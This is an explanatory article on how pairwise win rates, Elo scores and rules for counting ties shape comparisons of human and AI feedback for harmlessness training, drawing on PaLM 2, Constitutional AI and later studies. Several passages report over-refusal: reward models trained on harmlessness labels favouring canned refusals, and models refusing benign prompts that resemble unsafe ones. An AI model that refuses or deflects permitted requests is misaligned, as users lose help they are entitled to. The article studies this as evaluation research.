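# What pairwise win rates hide when comparing human and AI feedback on harmlessness

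## How a win rate between two training methods is produced

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. A model with only this training makes a poor assistant because it may ramble, invent facts, or explain how to embezzle money. Developers therefore train it further on preferences. A person or another language model, called the feedback source, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then makes responses like the winner more likely. Developers first used paid human raters as the feedback source, but since 2022 they have often used language models.

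Harmlessness is one of the qualities developers train this way. A harmless model avoids responses that hurt the user or help the user hurt someone else. Researchers often use a win rate to test whether AI feedback produces as harmless a model as human feedback does. They put responses from the two finished models side by side, ask which is better, and count how often each model's response is chosen.

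### The feedback source and the judge

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the method (RLHF) in three stages. Developers first fine-tune the language model on good example answers to get a supervised baseline. Next, people compare pairs of responses, and the developers use these comparisons to fit a second network, the reward model, which scores responses so that preferred ones tend to score higher. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the baseline. The method relies on comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, especially for qualities like tone or safety.

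In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model, rather than a person, reads the two responses and picks one. The later steps can stay the same. People still write the labelling model's instructions, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the feedback in RLAIF as grounded in a "constitution", a set of rules that people write down. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the 2022 method that gave RLAIF its name, trained its reward model on AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025).

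After training, a judge compares the finished models. The judge can be a person or a model, whichever supplied the training feedback. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2024) trained models on both kinds of feedback and had people judge the results. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li et al., 2025) used one AI model (LLaMA-3.3-70B) to label the training pairs and another (GPT-4o) to judge. A claim that AI feedback works as well as human feedback may therefore be based on people's judgments or on a language model's.

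The distinction between supplying feedback and judging matters most when the same model does both. A model trained on GPT-4o's preferences has learned to produce responses GPT-4o prefers, so a GPT-4o judge may favor it. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, guarded against this by taking their AI labels from GPT-4o and using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from a different company, as the judge. The term "evaluator" can refer to either role. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, it means the AI that supplies feedback during training, while elsewhere it often means the judge.

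### From single judgements to a score

A win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which the judge prefers one model's response to the other's. A model that wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons has a win rate of 60 percent, and a win rate of 50 percent means the judge had no overall preference. A win rate always depends on both models. Lin and colleagues, for example, report a harmlessness win rate of 92 percent for a small Gemma model trained with their method, compared with the same model before that training. This figure measures improvement over the starting model, so it cannot be compared with a win rate that another model earned against a different opponent.

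The harmless rate is the share of a model's responses that the judge labels harmless when reading each one alone. Because the judge doesn't compare responses, two models can both score 95 percent or both score 30 percent.

An Elo score, which takes its name from the rating system used in chess, turns comparison results into one number per model. Behind it stands the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a strength r and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between strengths:

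P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

With equal strengths the exponential is 1 and the chance is one half. Suppose instead that A wins 75 percent of the time. Its odds are then three to one, so r_A − r_B must equal the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. Elo scores stretch this scale so that a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

Elo gap = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

where p is the win rate. For 75 percent the gap comes to 400 × log10(3), or about 191 points. A win rate of 64 percent gives about 100 points, and 50 percent gives zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model would leave every predicted win rate where it was, so only the differences mean anything.

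The same formula is used in both training and evaluation. In training, r describes a single response, and developers obtain the reward model by fitting r to the feedback source's choices. In evaluation, r describes a whole model. Giving each model one Elo score involves an easily missed assumption that the gap between two models is the same for every prompt. Liu and colleagues allow this gap to vary with the prompt, and treat the ordinary Bradley-Terry model as the special case in which it does not.

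### The PaLM 2 comparison

Liu and colleagues write that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarization and dialogue, citing work by Lee and colleagues, a team at Google that circulated its results in 2023 and published them in 2024. The study used both a win rate and a harmless rate, and the two gave different results.

All the models came from Google's PaLM 2 family. The team trained copies of PaLM 2 Extra-Small on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For harmless dialogue, it used a public Anthropic dataset of more than 40,000 training conversations, each with two possible replies and a human label marking the safer one. The team trained the RLHF reward model on those labels. For RLAIF, it kept the conversations and replies but replaced the human labels with choices made by the much larger PaLM 2 Large. It gave that model two worked examples,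 one about embezzlement and one about ransomware, and asked which reply was more harmful. Because the order of the replies can affect a language model's choice, the team asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers.

The two arms were well matched, though not perfectly. Each human label recorded only which reply was chosen, while each AI label gave a pair of probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.4. Only the RLAIF reward model could therefore learn that two replies were nearly equal. An AI judge also played a small part in choosing which saved version of each trained model went to the human raters. The team based that choice on reward scores, a dozen or so examples, and win rates over the baseline as judged by an off-the-shelf language model.

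The final judgments came from human evaluators, who completed about 2,000 rating tasks across the study, with three raters on each. For summaries and helpful dialogue, they saw the competing responses together and ranked them from best to worst, without ties. The team calculated the pairwise win rates from these rankings. For harmless dialogue, the evaluators rated each response separately as harmless or harmful.

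| Task | Measure | RLAIF | RLHF | Baseline | RLAIF against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Win rate over baseline | 71% | 73% | – | 50% |
| Helpful dialogue | Win rate over baseline | 63% | 64% | – | 52% |
| Harmless dialogue | Harmless rate | 88% | 76% | 64% | no win rate |

RLAIF and RLHF perform about equally on the first two tasks. The small differences between their win rates against the baseline are not statistically significant, and neither head-to-head win rate is distinguishable from 50 percent. As a rough check, the Bradley-Terry formula can be applied to summarization, where RLAIF's 71 percent and RLHF's 73 percent correspond to leads of about 156 and 173 Elo points over the baseline. Those leads predict that RLAIF would beat RLHF 47.5 percent of the time. Raters preferred RLAIF 50 percent of the time, which is close to the prediction, so a single scale of strength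 describes these three models fairly well.

Raters tend to prefer longer answers, and both trained models wrote longer summaries than the baseline did, which can inflate their win rates. When Lee and colleagues estimated the results at equal length, the summarization win rates over the baseline fell to 59 and 61 percent, so much of the apparent gain from training came from length. The head-to-head win rates moved only to 47 percent for summaries and 50 percent for helpful dialogue, which left the two feedback sources about equal.

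For harmlessness, the team used a different metric and found a gap in favour of AI feedback. The model trained on AI feedback gave a harmful response 12 percent of the time, and the model trained on human feedback 24 percent. The difference is statistically significant, and the length correction widens it slightly, to harmless rates of 91 and 78 percent. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports "comparable performance" across all three tasks, although the parity result concerns only summarization and helpfulness. A reader who stops at the abstract will think the experiment also found the two methods equal on harmlessness.

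Lee and colleagues changed the metric because they found "many responses are equally safe, making it difficult to assign relative rankings". A rater who must rank two polite refusals of the same bomb-making question has no basis for choosing between them. This is a good reason, and it applies to any harmlessness comparison that reports a win rate.

The AI labels did not look especially good by the usual test, agreement with human labels. PaLM 2 Large matched the human harmlessness labels on 69.2 to 72.1 percent of pairs, depending on the prompt, where chance would give 50. The team used the prompt with the highest agreement. On held-out pairs, the reward model trained on human labels picked the reply that people had preferred 72.1 percent of the time, and the one trained on AI labels did so 69.7 percent of the time. Human raters still put the RLHF model 12 points behind, though it should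 have come out slightly ahead if agreement with human labels were what made a model harmless. One possible explanation is that the human labels were noisy and the model learned more from a consistent labeller than from a crowd, but the experiment was not designed to separate that from other explanations.

### Comparisons since then

PaLM 2 dates from 2023, and the models being trained were its smallest size. Today's labellers and the models they train are far more capable. The parity claim has kept appearing for other models. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) reports that feedback from a weak language model matched or beat human feedback, with GPT-4 as one of the judges. That result concerns alignment performance in general. A better test for harmlessness would train one copy of a current model on human harmlessness labels and another on AI harmlessness labels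 for the same pairs, then score both on harmlessness alone.

Xu and colleagues started with a supervised model built on Qwen2.5-3B. They trained one copy on GPT-4o's labels and another on human labels for the same preference pairs. Their judge then compared each copy with the supervised model on about 4,000 test prompts. The copy trained on AI labels beat the supervised model 49.2 percent of the time, and the copy trained on human labels beat it 55.7 percent of the time. This looks like a clear win for human labels and the reverse of the PaLM 2 harmlessness result.

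The 55.7 percent win rate comes from human labels that the team had altered. They trained a reward model on all the original labels, then flipped the quarter that conflicted with its scores because they thought many of those were mistakes. With the original labels, the win rate was 51.0 percent. Sampling error on 4,000 prompts is about 1.5 points either way, so neither 49.2 nor 51.0 percent can be distinguished from an even split, and most of the 6.5-point gap between 49.2 and 55.7 percent appears only after the labels were changed. The win rate also doesn't isolate harmlessness, because the dataset mixes helpfulness and harmlessness conversations and the judge was instructed to choose the response that was more helpful and harmless while also being concise. A model could improve on one of these qualities, get worse on another and have the same win rate.

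Other recent work on harmlessness compares AI labelling methods with one another. The baselines that Lin and colleagues list are all forms of AI feedback, so their win rates measure how much one way of using AI labels improves on another. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) likewise compares AI-based labelling schemes by training the same model under each, but it reports refusal rates instead of win rates. Under the paper's own scheme, the model's refusals fell from 86.1 to 85.0 percent on 655 toxic prompts, and from 45.2 to 40.8 percent on 1,319 benign prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Training therefore reduced needless refusals more than proper ones. Neither comparison includes human labels, so the evidence for AI feedback's 12-point advantage on harmlessness still comes from PaLM 2.

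How well AI labels match human ones can depend on whether the labeller compares two responses or scores each one separately. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) tested AI labellers against human preferences both ways, comparing the separate scores afterwards. For Llama-3.1-405B on harmlessness, agreement with people was 60.25 percent when it chose between two responses and 81.58 percent when it scored them. On summarization and helpfulness, scoring raised agreement by only six or seven points. Some of the 21-point gap on harmlessness may come from safety training, since the older Llama-3 produced so many invalid judgements on the harmlessness pairs that its results had to be left out.

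## How ties are counted when both responses are equally safe

Lee and colleagues found that judges comparing two responses for harmlessness often see no difference between them. Researchers who report a win rate therefore need a rule for counting ties, and the choice of rule can change the harmlessness win rate by tens of percentage points.

How ties are counted matters a lot because ties can make up most of the data. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested a way of making models' answers to sensitive prompts more helpful without making them less safe. A Gemma 4 model compared seven models' new answers with their original ones and was allowed to call a tie. On harmlessness, it called a tie in 90.6 to 100 percent of comparisons, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Two answers from one model probably tie more often than answers from two differently trained models.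 But in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) got a similar figure from nine separately built programs for detecting toxic comments. When they rounded each program's score to "toxic" or "not toxic", 88 percent of the pairwise comparisons became ties.

A coarse judge can also produce ties between responses that differ. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gave GPT-5 the same 7,000 pairs of chat responses in two ways. When GPT-5 scored each response alone from 0 to 100, the two scores were equal in 59.8 percent of pairs. When it saw both responses together and could pick one or call a tie, it called a tie in only 3.9 percent. The reference labels favoured one response in 3,662 of the pairs with equal scores, and GPT-5 picked that response 78.5 percent of the time when it compared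 the two directly. Direct comparison can still produce many ties in harmlessness evaluations, though. The judge in *SHARD* saw both responses together and called ties in at least nine pairs out of ten.

### Four rules for the same votes

Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 1,000 prompts. It calls 850 ties, prefers A's response 90 times and prefers B's 60 times. A researcher can drop the ties, give each model half a win for every tie, or count a tie as a win for neither. The researcher can also forbid ties, so the judge has to pick a winner in those 850 pairs based on something other than safety.

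| Rule | Calculation | A's score |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 90 / 150 | 60% |
| Half credit | (90 + 425) / 1,000 | 51.5% |
| Win for neither | 90 / 1,000 | 9% |
| Forbid ties; judge favours A's style in 65% of them | (90 + 552.5) / 1,000 | 64.3% |
| Forbid ties; judge favours B's style in 65% of them | (90 + 297.5) / 1,000 | 38.8% |

A reader who saw only the 60 percent figure would think A is clearly safer, while one who saw only 51.5 percent would think the two are about equal. Anyone who saw only 9 percent and assumed that 50 means even would think A did much worse than B, although B scores 6 percent under the same rule.

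The choice between dropping ties and giving them half credit changes the size of A's lead, but hardly changes how sure one can be that the lead exists. If A and B were equally likely to win a decisive comparison, a split as lopsided as 90 to 60 would occur less than 2 percent of the time. The half-credit score of 51.5 percent also differs from 50 by more than chance would easily explain, because its margin of error is only about 1.2 points either way. The usual margin for 1,000 votes is about 3 points, but the score varies less here because so many votes are ties that each add exactly one half.

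A common convention is to count a tie as half a win for each response. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), a paper on steering models away from several kinds of harm, does this when comparing general answer quality, and Levtsov and Ustalov do it in their rankings. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI systems that carry out research tasks, counts a tie as a win for neither. The choice barely matters there because only 4 of 168 pairs tied on one benchmark and 6 of 189 on the other. Under the same rule, two models whose responses are usually equally safe would both score near zero on harmlessness.

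Landesberg's data show how much a result can change depending on whether ties are dropped or given half credit. The data measure how often the judge agreed with the reference preference rather than win rates, but the arithmetic is the same. When GPT-5 scored each response separately, agreement was 75.2 percent with ties dropped and 60.5 percent with each tie counted as half right. With direct comparisons, which had few ties, the figures were 81.1 and 80.6 percent.

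Forbidding ties is the riskiest choice for harmlessness. *STARS* (2025), a paper on steering a model's output during generation, had GPT-4o judge which of two responses was more harmless and told it not to declare a tie. The paper computes its win rate as wins divided by wins plus losses. Studies that drop ties use the same formula, so a reader who saw only the formula could easily think the ties had been dropped, when GPT-4o had turned them into wins and losses.

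If a judge forced to choose flipped a coin for each tie, A would score 51.5 percent on average in the worked example, the same as with half credit, but the coin flips would add an error of about 3 points either way. Real judges also have preferences, and one who favoured B's style in just 51.8 percent of the tied pairs would erase A's lead, because the example has 850 ties and only 150 real differences. *STARS* shuffled the order of the responses and repeated each evaluation three times, which guards against a preference for whichever response comes first. Shuffling doesn't correct for a preference for one model's style, because the style stays with the response wherever it appears.

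There is a case for pressing judges to choose, because two responses can both be harmful without being equally harmful, and a judge who may call a tie can use it to avoid a hard decision. Under the guidelines for *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a collection of human safety preferences, annotators should mark the safer of two responses even when both fall at the same harm level, unless the content is very similar. That exception is important because a forced choice between two polite refusals gives almost no information about harm, unlike one between a detailed bomb recipe and a vague one.

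### From harmful rates to win rates

The connection between a win rate and the harmful rates behind it can be worked out exactly if each response gets a yes-or-no harm label. Let h_A and h_B be the shares of prompts on which A and B give a harmful response, and let b be the share on which both do. The judge prefers the harmless response when the labels differ and calls a tie when they match. Every prompt then falls into one of four groups:

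| | B harmless | B harmful |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless | Tie: 1 − h_A − h_B + b | A wins: h_B − b |
| A harmful | B wins: h_A − b | Tie: b |

A wins where B fails alone, which is B's harmful rate minus the prompts on which both fail. Adding half of each group of ties gives the half-credit win rate:

(h_B − b) + ½(1 − h_A − h_B + 2b) = ½ + (h_B − h_A)/2

The overlap b cancels out. If the two models keep their harmful rates but fail together on one more prompt, each model loses one win, and two ties replace those wins. A's two half-credits for the ties exactly offset its lost win. The half-credit win rate therefore depends only on the difference between the harmful rates, which is twice the win rate's distance from 50 percent. In the worked example, 51.5 percent means that A's harmful rate is 3 points lower than B's.

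Dropping the ties leaves only the prompts on which exactly one model failed, so the decisive win rate is:

(h_B − b) / (h_A + h_B − 2b)

Here the overlap stays in, and it can matter a great deal. Take the PaLM 2 harmful rates, 12 percent with AI feedback and 24 percent with human feedback. With the AI-feedback model as A, half credit gives ½ + 0.12/2, or 56 percent. The decisive win rate depends on how often the models failed on the same prompts:

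| Prompts on which both fail | Share of ties | Half-credit win rate | Decisive win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 56% | 67% |
| 2.9% (failures independent) | 70% | 56% | 70% |
| 6% | 76% | 56% | 75% |
| 12% (A fails only where B does) | 88% | 56% | 100% |

This is an illustration, not a finding about PaLM 2. Lee and colleagues reported the two harmful rates but not how often both models failed on the same prompt, so the paper doesn't show which row is closest. Models tend to fail on the same prompts, which would put the overlap above the 2.9 percent expected by chance.

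When no failures overlap, the decisive win rate depends only on the ratio of the two harmful rates. Harmful rates of 0.1 and 0.2 percent would also produce 67 percent, even though the models would differ on only 0.3 percent of prompts. Giving half credit for ties would produce 50.05 percent, which is also correct. A developer who wants to know whether users will notice a difference needs something like the half-credit figure, while one who wants to know which training method removes a larger fraction of the remaining failures may prefer a ratio.

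The formulas hold only if the judge applies the same standard to a pair as to a single response. It may not, since *Direct Advantage Regression* found a gap between choosing and scoring. The judge must also call a tie whenever both responses are harmful. If it picks the less harmful one instead, some ties become wins and losses, and doubling the distance from 50 percent no longer gives the gap between the harmful rates.

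### Both safe and both harmful

If the 850 ties in the worked example are all pairs of safe responses, A's harmful rate is 6 percent and B's is 9 percent, but if they are all pairs of harmful responses, the rates are 91 and 94 percent. A judge with a single "tie" button would record 850 ties, 90 wins for A and 60 wins for B in both cases. Dropping ties, giving each model half credit or counting a win for neither therefore can't distinguish two fairly safe models from two dangerous ones.

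Ties in which both responses are unsafe can be common. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, says that in its safety preference data, one response was safe and the other unsafe in 18 percent of pairs, both were safe in 47 percent, and both were unsafe in 35 percent. If raters could only label each response safe or unsafe, and matching labels counted as a tie, 82 percent of those pairs would be ties, and both responses would be unsafe in more than two in five of the ties. Meta collected the pairs for training, so these percentages don't measure how often the finished models gave unsafe responses.

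A second tie option separates pairs in which both responses are good from pairs in which both are bad. In the manual part of its safety comparison, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) used four possible answers for each pair: both responses good, both poor, the first better, or the second better. Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare anonymous models, also has separate options for "tie" and "both are bad". Of the roughly 1.8 million votes that Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 18.7 percent were for "tie" and 17.0 percent were for "both are bad", which a single option would have combined into 35.7 percent.

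Counting "both are bad" votes as ordinary ties would have hidden a change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu followed pairs of models whose versions stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. Within a pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ordinary ties stayed flat. During 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner also stayed flat. The researchers attribute the rise to voters becoming harder to please, after checking that changes in the prompts and the website didn't explain it.

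If Arena had offered only one tie button, the rise in "both are bad" votes would have looked like models becoming more alike. Win rates that count each tie as half a win would also have shifted. A model that wins two thirds of decisive votes scores about 61 percent if 35.7 percent of votes are ties. If "both are bad" votes then rise by 7.8 percentage points, as they did in fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, its score falls to about 59 percent, even though nobody has changed their mind about which model is better. In Arena, "bad" can mean unhelpful or wrong as well as harmful, so the shift may be a different size for safety judgements.

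Researchers can also distinguish the two kinds of tie by rating each response separately. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI study, reviewers saw two responses side by side but first scored each one's safety from 0 to 3. Manoranjan and colleagues added separate ratings because a comparison full of ties "does not by itself certify" that the responses are safe. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, rated 91.5 to 100 percent of the trained models' responses as safe, which suggests that most of their ties were between two safe responses.

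### Statistical models with room for ties

The Bradley-Terry model assigns no probability to a tie, because the two language models' chances of winning add up to one. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) therefore calls it poorly suited to language model evaluation, where ties are frequent. Chatbot Arena's early rankings counted each tie as half a win and half a loss, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024).

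Two older extensions treat the tie as an outcome of its own. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set out both in order to train models on tied pairs. In the version that Davidson published in 1970, each model has a positive strength λ, which equals e raised to the power of its Bradley-Terry rating r. The chances are:

P(A beats B) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν√(λ_A λ_B))

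P(tie) = 2ν√(λ_A λ_B) / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν√(λ_A λ_B))

The probability of each outcome is its weight divided by the sum of all three weights. A win for A has weight λ_A, a win for B has weight λ_B, and a tie has weight 2ν√(λ_A λ_B), where λ_A and λ_B are the strengths of the two models. The square root is the geometric mean of the strengths, which makes a tie most likely when the models are equally strong. The parameter ν sets how common ties are overall. With equal strengths and ν = 1, half of all comparisons end in a tie, and with ν = 0 the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

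In the worked example, A beats B 90 times to 60, so λ_A is 1.5 times λ_B. The 850 ties then give a ν of about 5.8. Davidson's model thus estimates the gap between A and B from the decisive votes and uses ν to account for the ties. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes Davidson's model as a gate that first determines whether there is a winner and then which side wins.

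Rao and Kupper's 1967 model assumes that a judge can't notice a very small difference, so the perceived difference has to pass a threshold before one side wins. The chance that A beats B is λ_A / (λ_A + θλ_B), where θ (theta) is at least 1 and grows with the threshold. The threshold affects both how often the judge calls a tie and who wins the rest, so the ties also influence the estimated gap. Under this model, the same 1,000 votes give an estimate that A is only about 1.25 times as strong as B.

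On the Elo scale, Davidson's model puts A about 70 points ahead of B, the same gap as dropping the ties. Rao and Kupper's model gives about 38 points, and half credit in an ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives about 10. A published Elo gap on harmlessness therefore means little without the tie rule used to calculate it. The ranking of the models can depend less on the tie rule than the gaps between them do. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that when every pair of models meets equally often, Davidson's model ranks them in the same order as a scheme giving two points for a win and one for a tie, which is equivalent to half credit.

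Adding a parameter for ties doesn't guarantee a better fit. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) compared Davidson's model, which has such a parameter, with simpler rules, including dropping ties and splitting them in half, on comparisons between machine learning algorithms. Davidson's model did significantly worse, which the paper calls unexpected. Levtsov and Ustalov found that ordinary Bradley-Terry rankings that count a tie as half a win for each side need many more comparisons to settle when a large share are ties.

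Neither Davidson's model nor Rao and Kupper's separates a safe tie from a harmful one. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a version that does, using Arena's "both bad" votes. They added a fictitious bad model with a fixed strength of 1 as a third competitor, and set the chance of a "both bad" vote at 1 / (1 + λ_A + λ_B). That chance is a third for two models of strength 1 and about 5 percent for two models of strength 9. The fictitious model anchors the scale, so raising every real model's rating by the same amount makes "both bad" votes less likely, whereas in an ordinary Elo table it would change no predictions.

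### Whether a draw means the models are equal

Davidson's model and the Rao-Kupper model both make ties more likely as two models get closer in strength. Half credit in an Elo system has a similar effect, since a draw pulls the two ratings together. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether draws do show that two models are close in strength. It used three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 106,000 text conversations, 24,000 comparisons of models that search the web and 30,000 of models that answer questions about images. Draws made up roughly 30 to 40 percent of each set.

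The researchers went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. In a second run, they skipped the update whenever a vote was a draw, but still tested the predictions on draws. Averaged over the datasets, skipping these updates raised the accuracy of all four rating systems by a relative 0.5 to 3 percent. The gains are small. Elo's accuracy on the search data, for instance, rose from 43.9 to 45.0 percent. But skipping the same number of updates at random gave no improvement, so the benefit didn't come simply from using fewer votes.

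The draws seemed to depend more on the question than on the models. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 queries for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37 percent more likely on the easiest queries and 35 percent more likely on the most objective ones. Any capable model can answer a very easy question, and a question with one right answer leaves little room for one response to beat another. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference, except that draws were slightly rarer among the tenth of pairs with the widest gaps.

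Tang and colleagues sort every vote into win, loss or draw. Their share of draws is close to 35.7 percent, the combined share of "tie" and "both are bad" votes in the older Arena data, so their draws probably include both. If so, some draws come from questions that were too hard for either model, and the link between draws and easy questions might be stronger among ordinary ties alone.

This evidence comes from general chat, search and image questions, and the finding may not hold for harmlessness prompts. The closest equivalent of an easy question would be a request so plainly dangerous that any safety-trained model refuses it. *SHARD* gives examples, such as a request for a particular nurse's home address, that both the original and the retrained model refused. For the finding to carry over, most ties would have to come from prompts like these, rather than from prompts where a model could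 easily go wrong but both were equally careful. Judges would also have to agree about what counts as harmful, as they do about the answer to an objective question. Finally, most ties would have to be between safe responses, because a prompt on which both models give a harmful answer is a hard one.

Researchers could test this by recording safe and harmful ties separately across many pairs of models and checking whether the same prompts keep producing them. Even if the pattern held, it would justify ignoring ties only when predicting which model wins the next comparison. When estimating how often a model does harm, leaving out prompts that both models handle safely would discard evidence about each of them.

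## How instructions about evasive answers change harmlessness scores

Researchers can also deal with ties by telling judges what to prefer when two responses are equally safe. In 2022, Anthropic asked people comparing its models for harmlessness to favour the less evasive response, but only in a tie. An evasive response refuses or deflects without engaging with the request or explaining the objection, as in "I can't answer that". Ties are so common in harmlessness comparisons that this instruction could decide a large share of the votes.

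### How the earlier labels rewarded evasion

Anthropic's models had become evasive partly because of how the company collected human feedback. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (April 2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke a model into saying something harmful. At every turn, the workers picked the more harmful of two responses, and the conversation continued from there. The other response became the preferred one in the training data. Workers decided for themselves what counted as harmful. The researchers later checked a sample of helpfulness and harmlessness labels and agreed with the workers only about 63 percent of the time.

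Under these rules a flat refusal is very hard to beat. "I can't answer that" contains nothing harmful, and a model only has to recognize a dangerous request to know when to use it. Some earlier models in the project gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues would have preferred a model that explained why a request was harmful and perhaps tried to talk the user out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". But workers always steered the conversation towards the worse response, so models could learn from the data what to avoid but little about what a good reply would look like.

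Anthropic later released the harmlessness labels. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read 4,200 of the responses that workers had preferred. They judged only 11.8 percent acceptable, meaning the model declined for safety reasons or helpfully explained the problem. Another 44.5 percent were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7 percent were harmful and had won because the alternative was worse.

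A reward model trained on these labels alone favours refusals almost everywhere. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 18 reward models this way and tested them on XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting needless refusals. The models picked the better response 98.7 percent of the time when refusing was right, but only 5.8 percent of the time when answering was right, where guessing would give 50. With helpfulness labels added, the figures were 86.1 and 63.9 percent. These models were tiny by current standards, and Bai and colleagues found that larger ones handle a mixture of the two kinds of label better.

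### The new instruction and the smaller gap

In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues aimed to train a model that was harmless without being evasive. They had a model critique and rewrite its own harmful answers, then fine-tuned another model on the rewrites. A language model compared pairs of the new model's responses, judging each pair by one of 16 written principles, and these AI labels replaced the human harmlessness labels in the reward model's training data. For comparison, they trained some RLHF models on human helpfulness labels alone and others on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

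Crowdworkers then talked to two models at once and chose between their responses at each turn. The team collected 8,135 harmlessness comparisons across 24 snapshots (saved versions of the models) and converted the results to Elo scores. Twenty-four snapshots make 276 pairs, so an even spread would give each pair only about 29 comparisons. Elo makes up for this by pooling each snapshot's results against all its opponents.

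This time the team told workers to prefer the less evasive response when both were equally harmless. But the paper describes the rule as covering "similarly harmless" responses in one place and any two harmless responses in another. A worker who applies the rule only when two responses are exactly equal in harm will penalize evasion less often than one who ignores small differences.

In April, the helpful-only RLHF model was far easier to provoke into harmful responses than the helpful-and-harmless one. In December, the harmlessness Elo gap between the two kinds of model was much smaller. Bai and colleagues suspect that the new instruction about evasive answers narrowed the gap, because it would lower the score of a model that gave canned refusals and raise the score of the helpful-only model.

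But the April and December tests used different models and workers as well as different instructions. The April workers came mainly from Mechanical Turk and Upwork, two online freelance marketplaces, while the December workers came from Surge AI, a data-labelling company. The December models also started from improved base models and skipped one of the earlier training steps. Any of these changes could have affected the gap.

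### How a tie-breaker can outweigh a difference in harm

The formula for the half-credit win rate needs only one more term to show how the instruction could have this effect. As before, let h_A and h_B be the shares of prompts on which models A and B give a harmful response. Let e_A be the share on which both responses are harmless but A loses for being more evasive, and let e_B be the same for B. All other ties still count as half a win for each side. Losing a tie costs a model half a win, so:

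A's win rate = ½ + (h_B − h_A)/2 − (e_A − e_B)/2

A tie lost to evasiveness therefore costs A exactly as much as one more harmful response would. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a helpful-and-harmless model gives harmful responses on 5 percent of prompts and a helpful-only model does so on 40 percent:

| Prompts on which the safer model loses a tie for evasiveness | Its win rate | Its Elo lead |
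|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% | 127 |
| 24% | 55.5% | 38 |
| 35% | 50% | 0 |

In the last row the models have the same score, although one of them gives harmful responses eight times as often as the other.

The penalty for evasiveness also depends on the opponent. A canned refusal still beats a harmful response, and it loses only when the other response is harmless and more forthcoming. An evasive model's win rate therefore drops most against harmless models that explain their objections, the kind Constitutional AI was meant to produce.

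### An absolute score that disagreed

Bai and colleagues also reported an absolute harmfulness score, which rates a model's responses without comparing them with another model's. The score comes from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), in which 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to provoke harmful responses from a model. After each conversation, the worker rated the attempt from 0 ("not successful") to 4 ("very successful"). For Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues trained a language model to predict this rating from the text of a conversation. They chose 64 prompts by hand, generated 256 responses to each from every model snapshot they scored, and averaged the predicted ratings.

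That makes 16,384 responses per snapshot, enough to give a precise average for those 64 prompts, but other prompts might give a different result. Bai and colleagues also warn that the score may not be well calibrated, because workers may interpret the rating scale differently. When Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate 1,000 of the conversations again, agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa rose to 0.49 when they counted only whether a rating was at least 3. About 50 workers had made roughly 80 percent of the attempts, so a few people's habits could strongly influence the score.

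Harm ratings can also change with details unrelated to harm. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people's ratings of the same dangerous content swung by 100 points when the wording changed.

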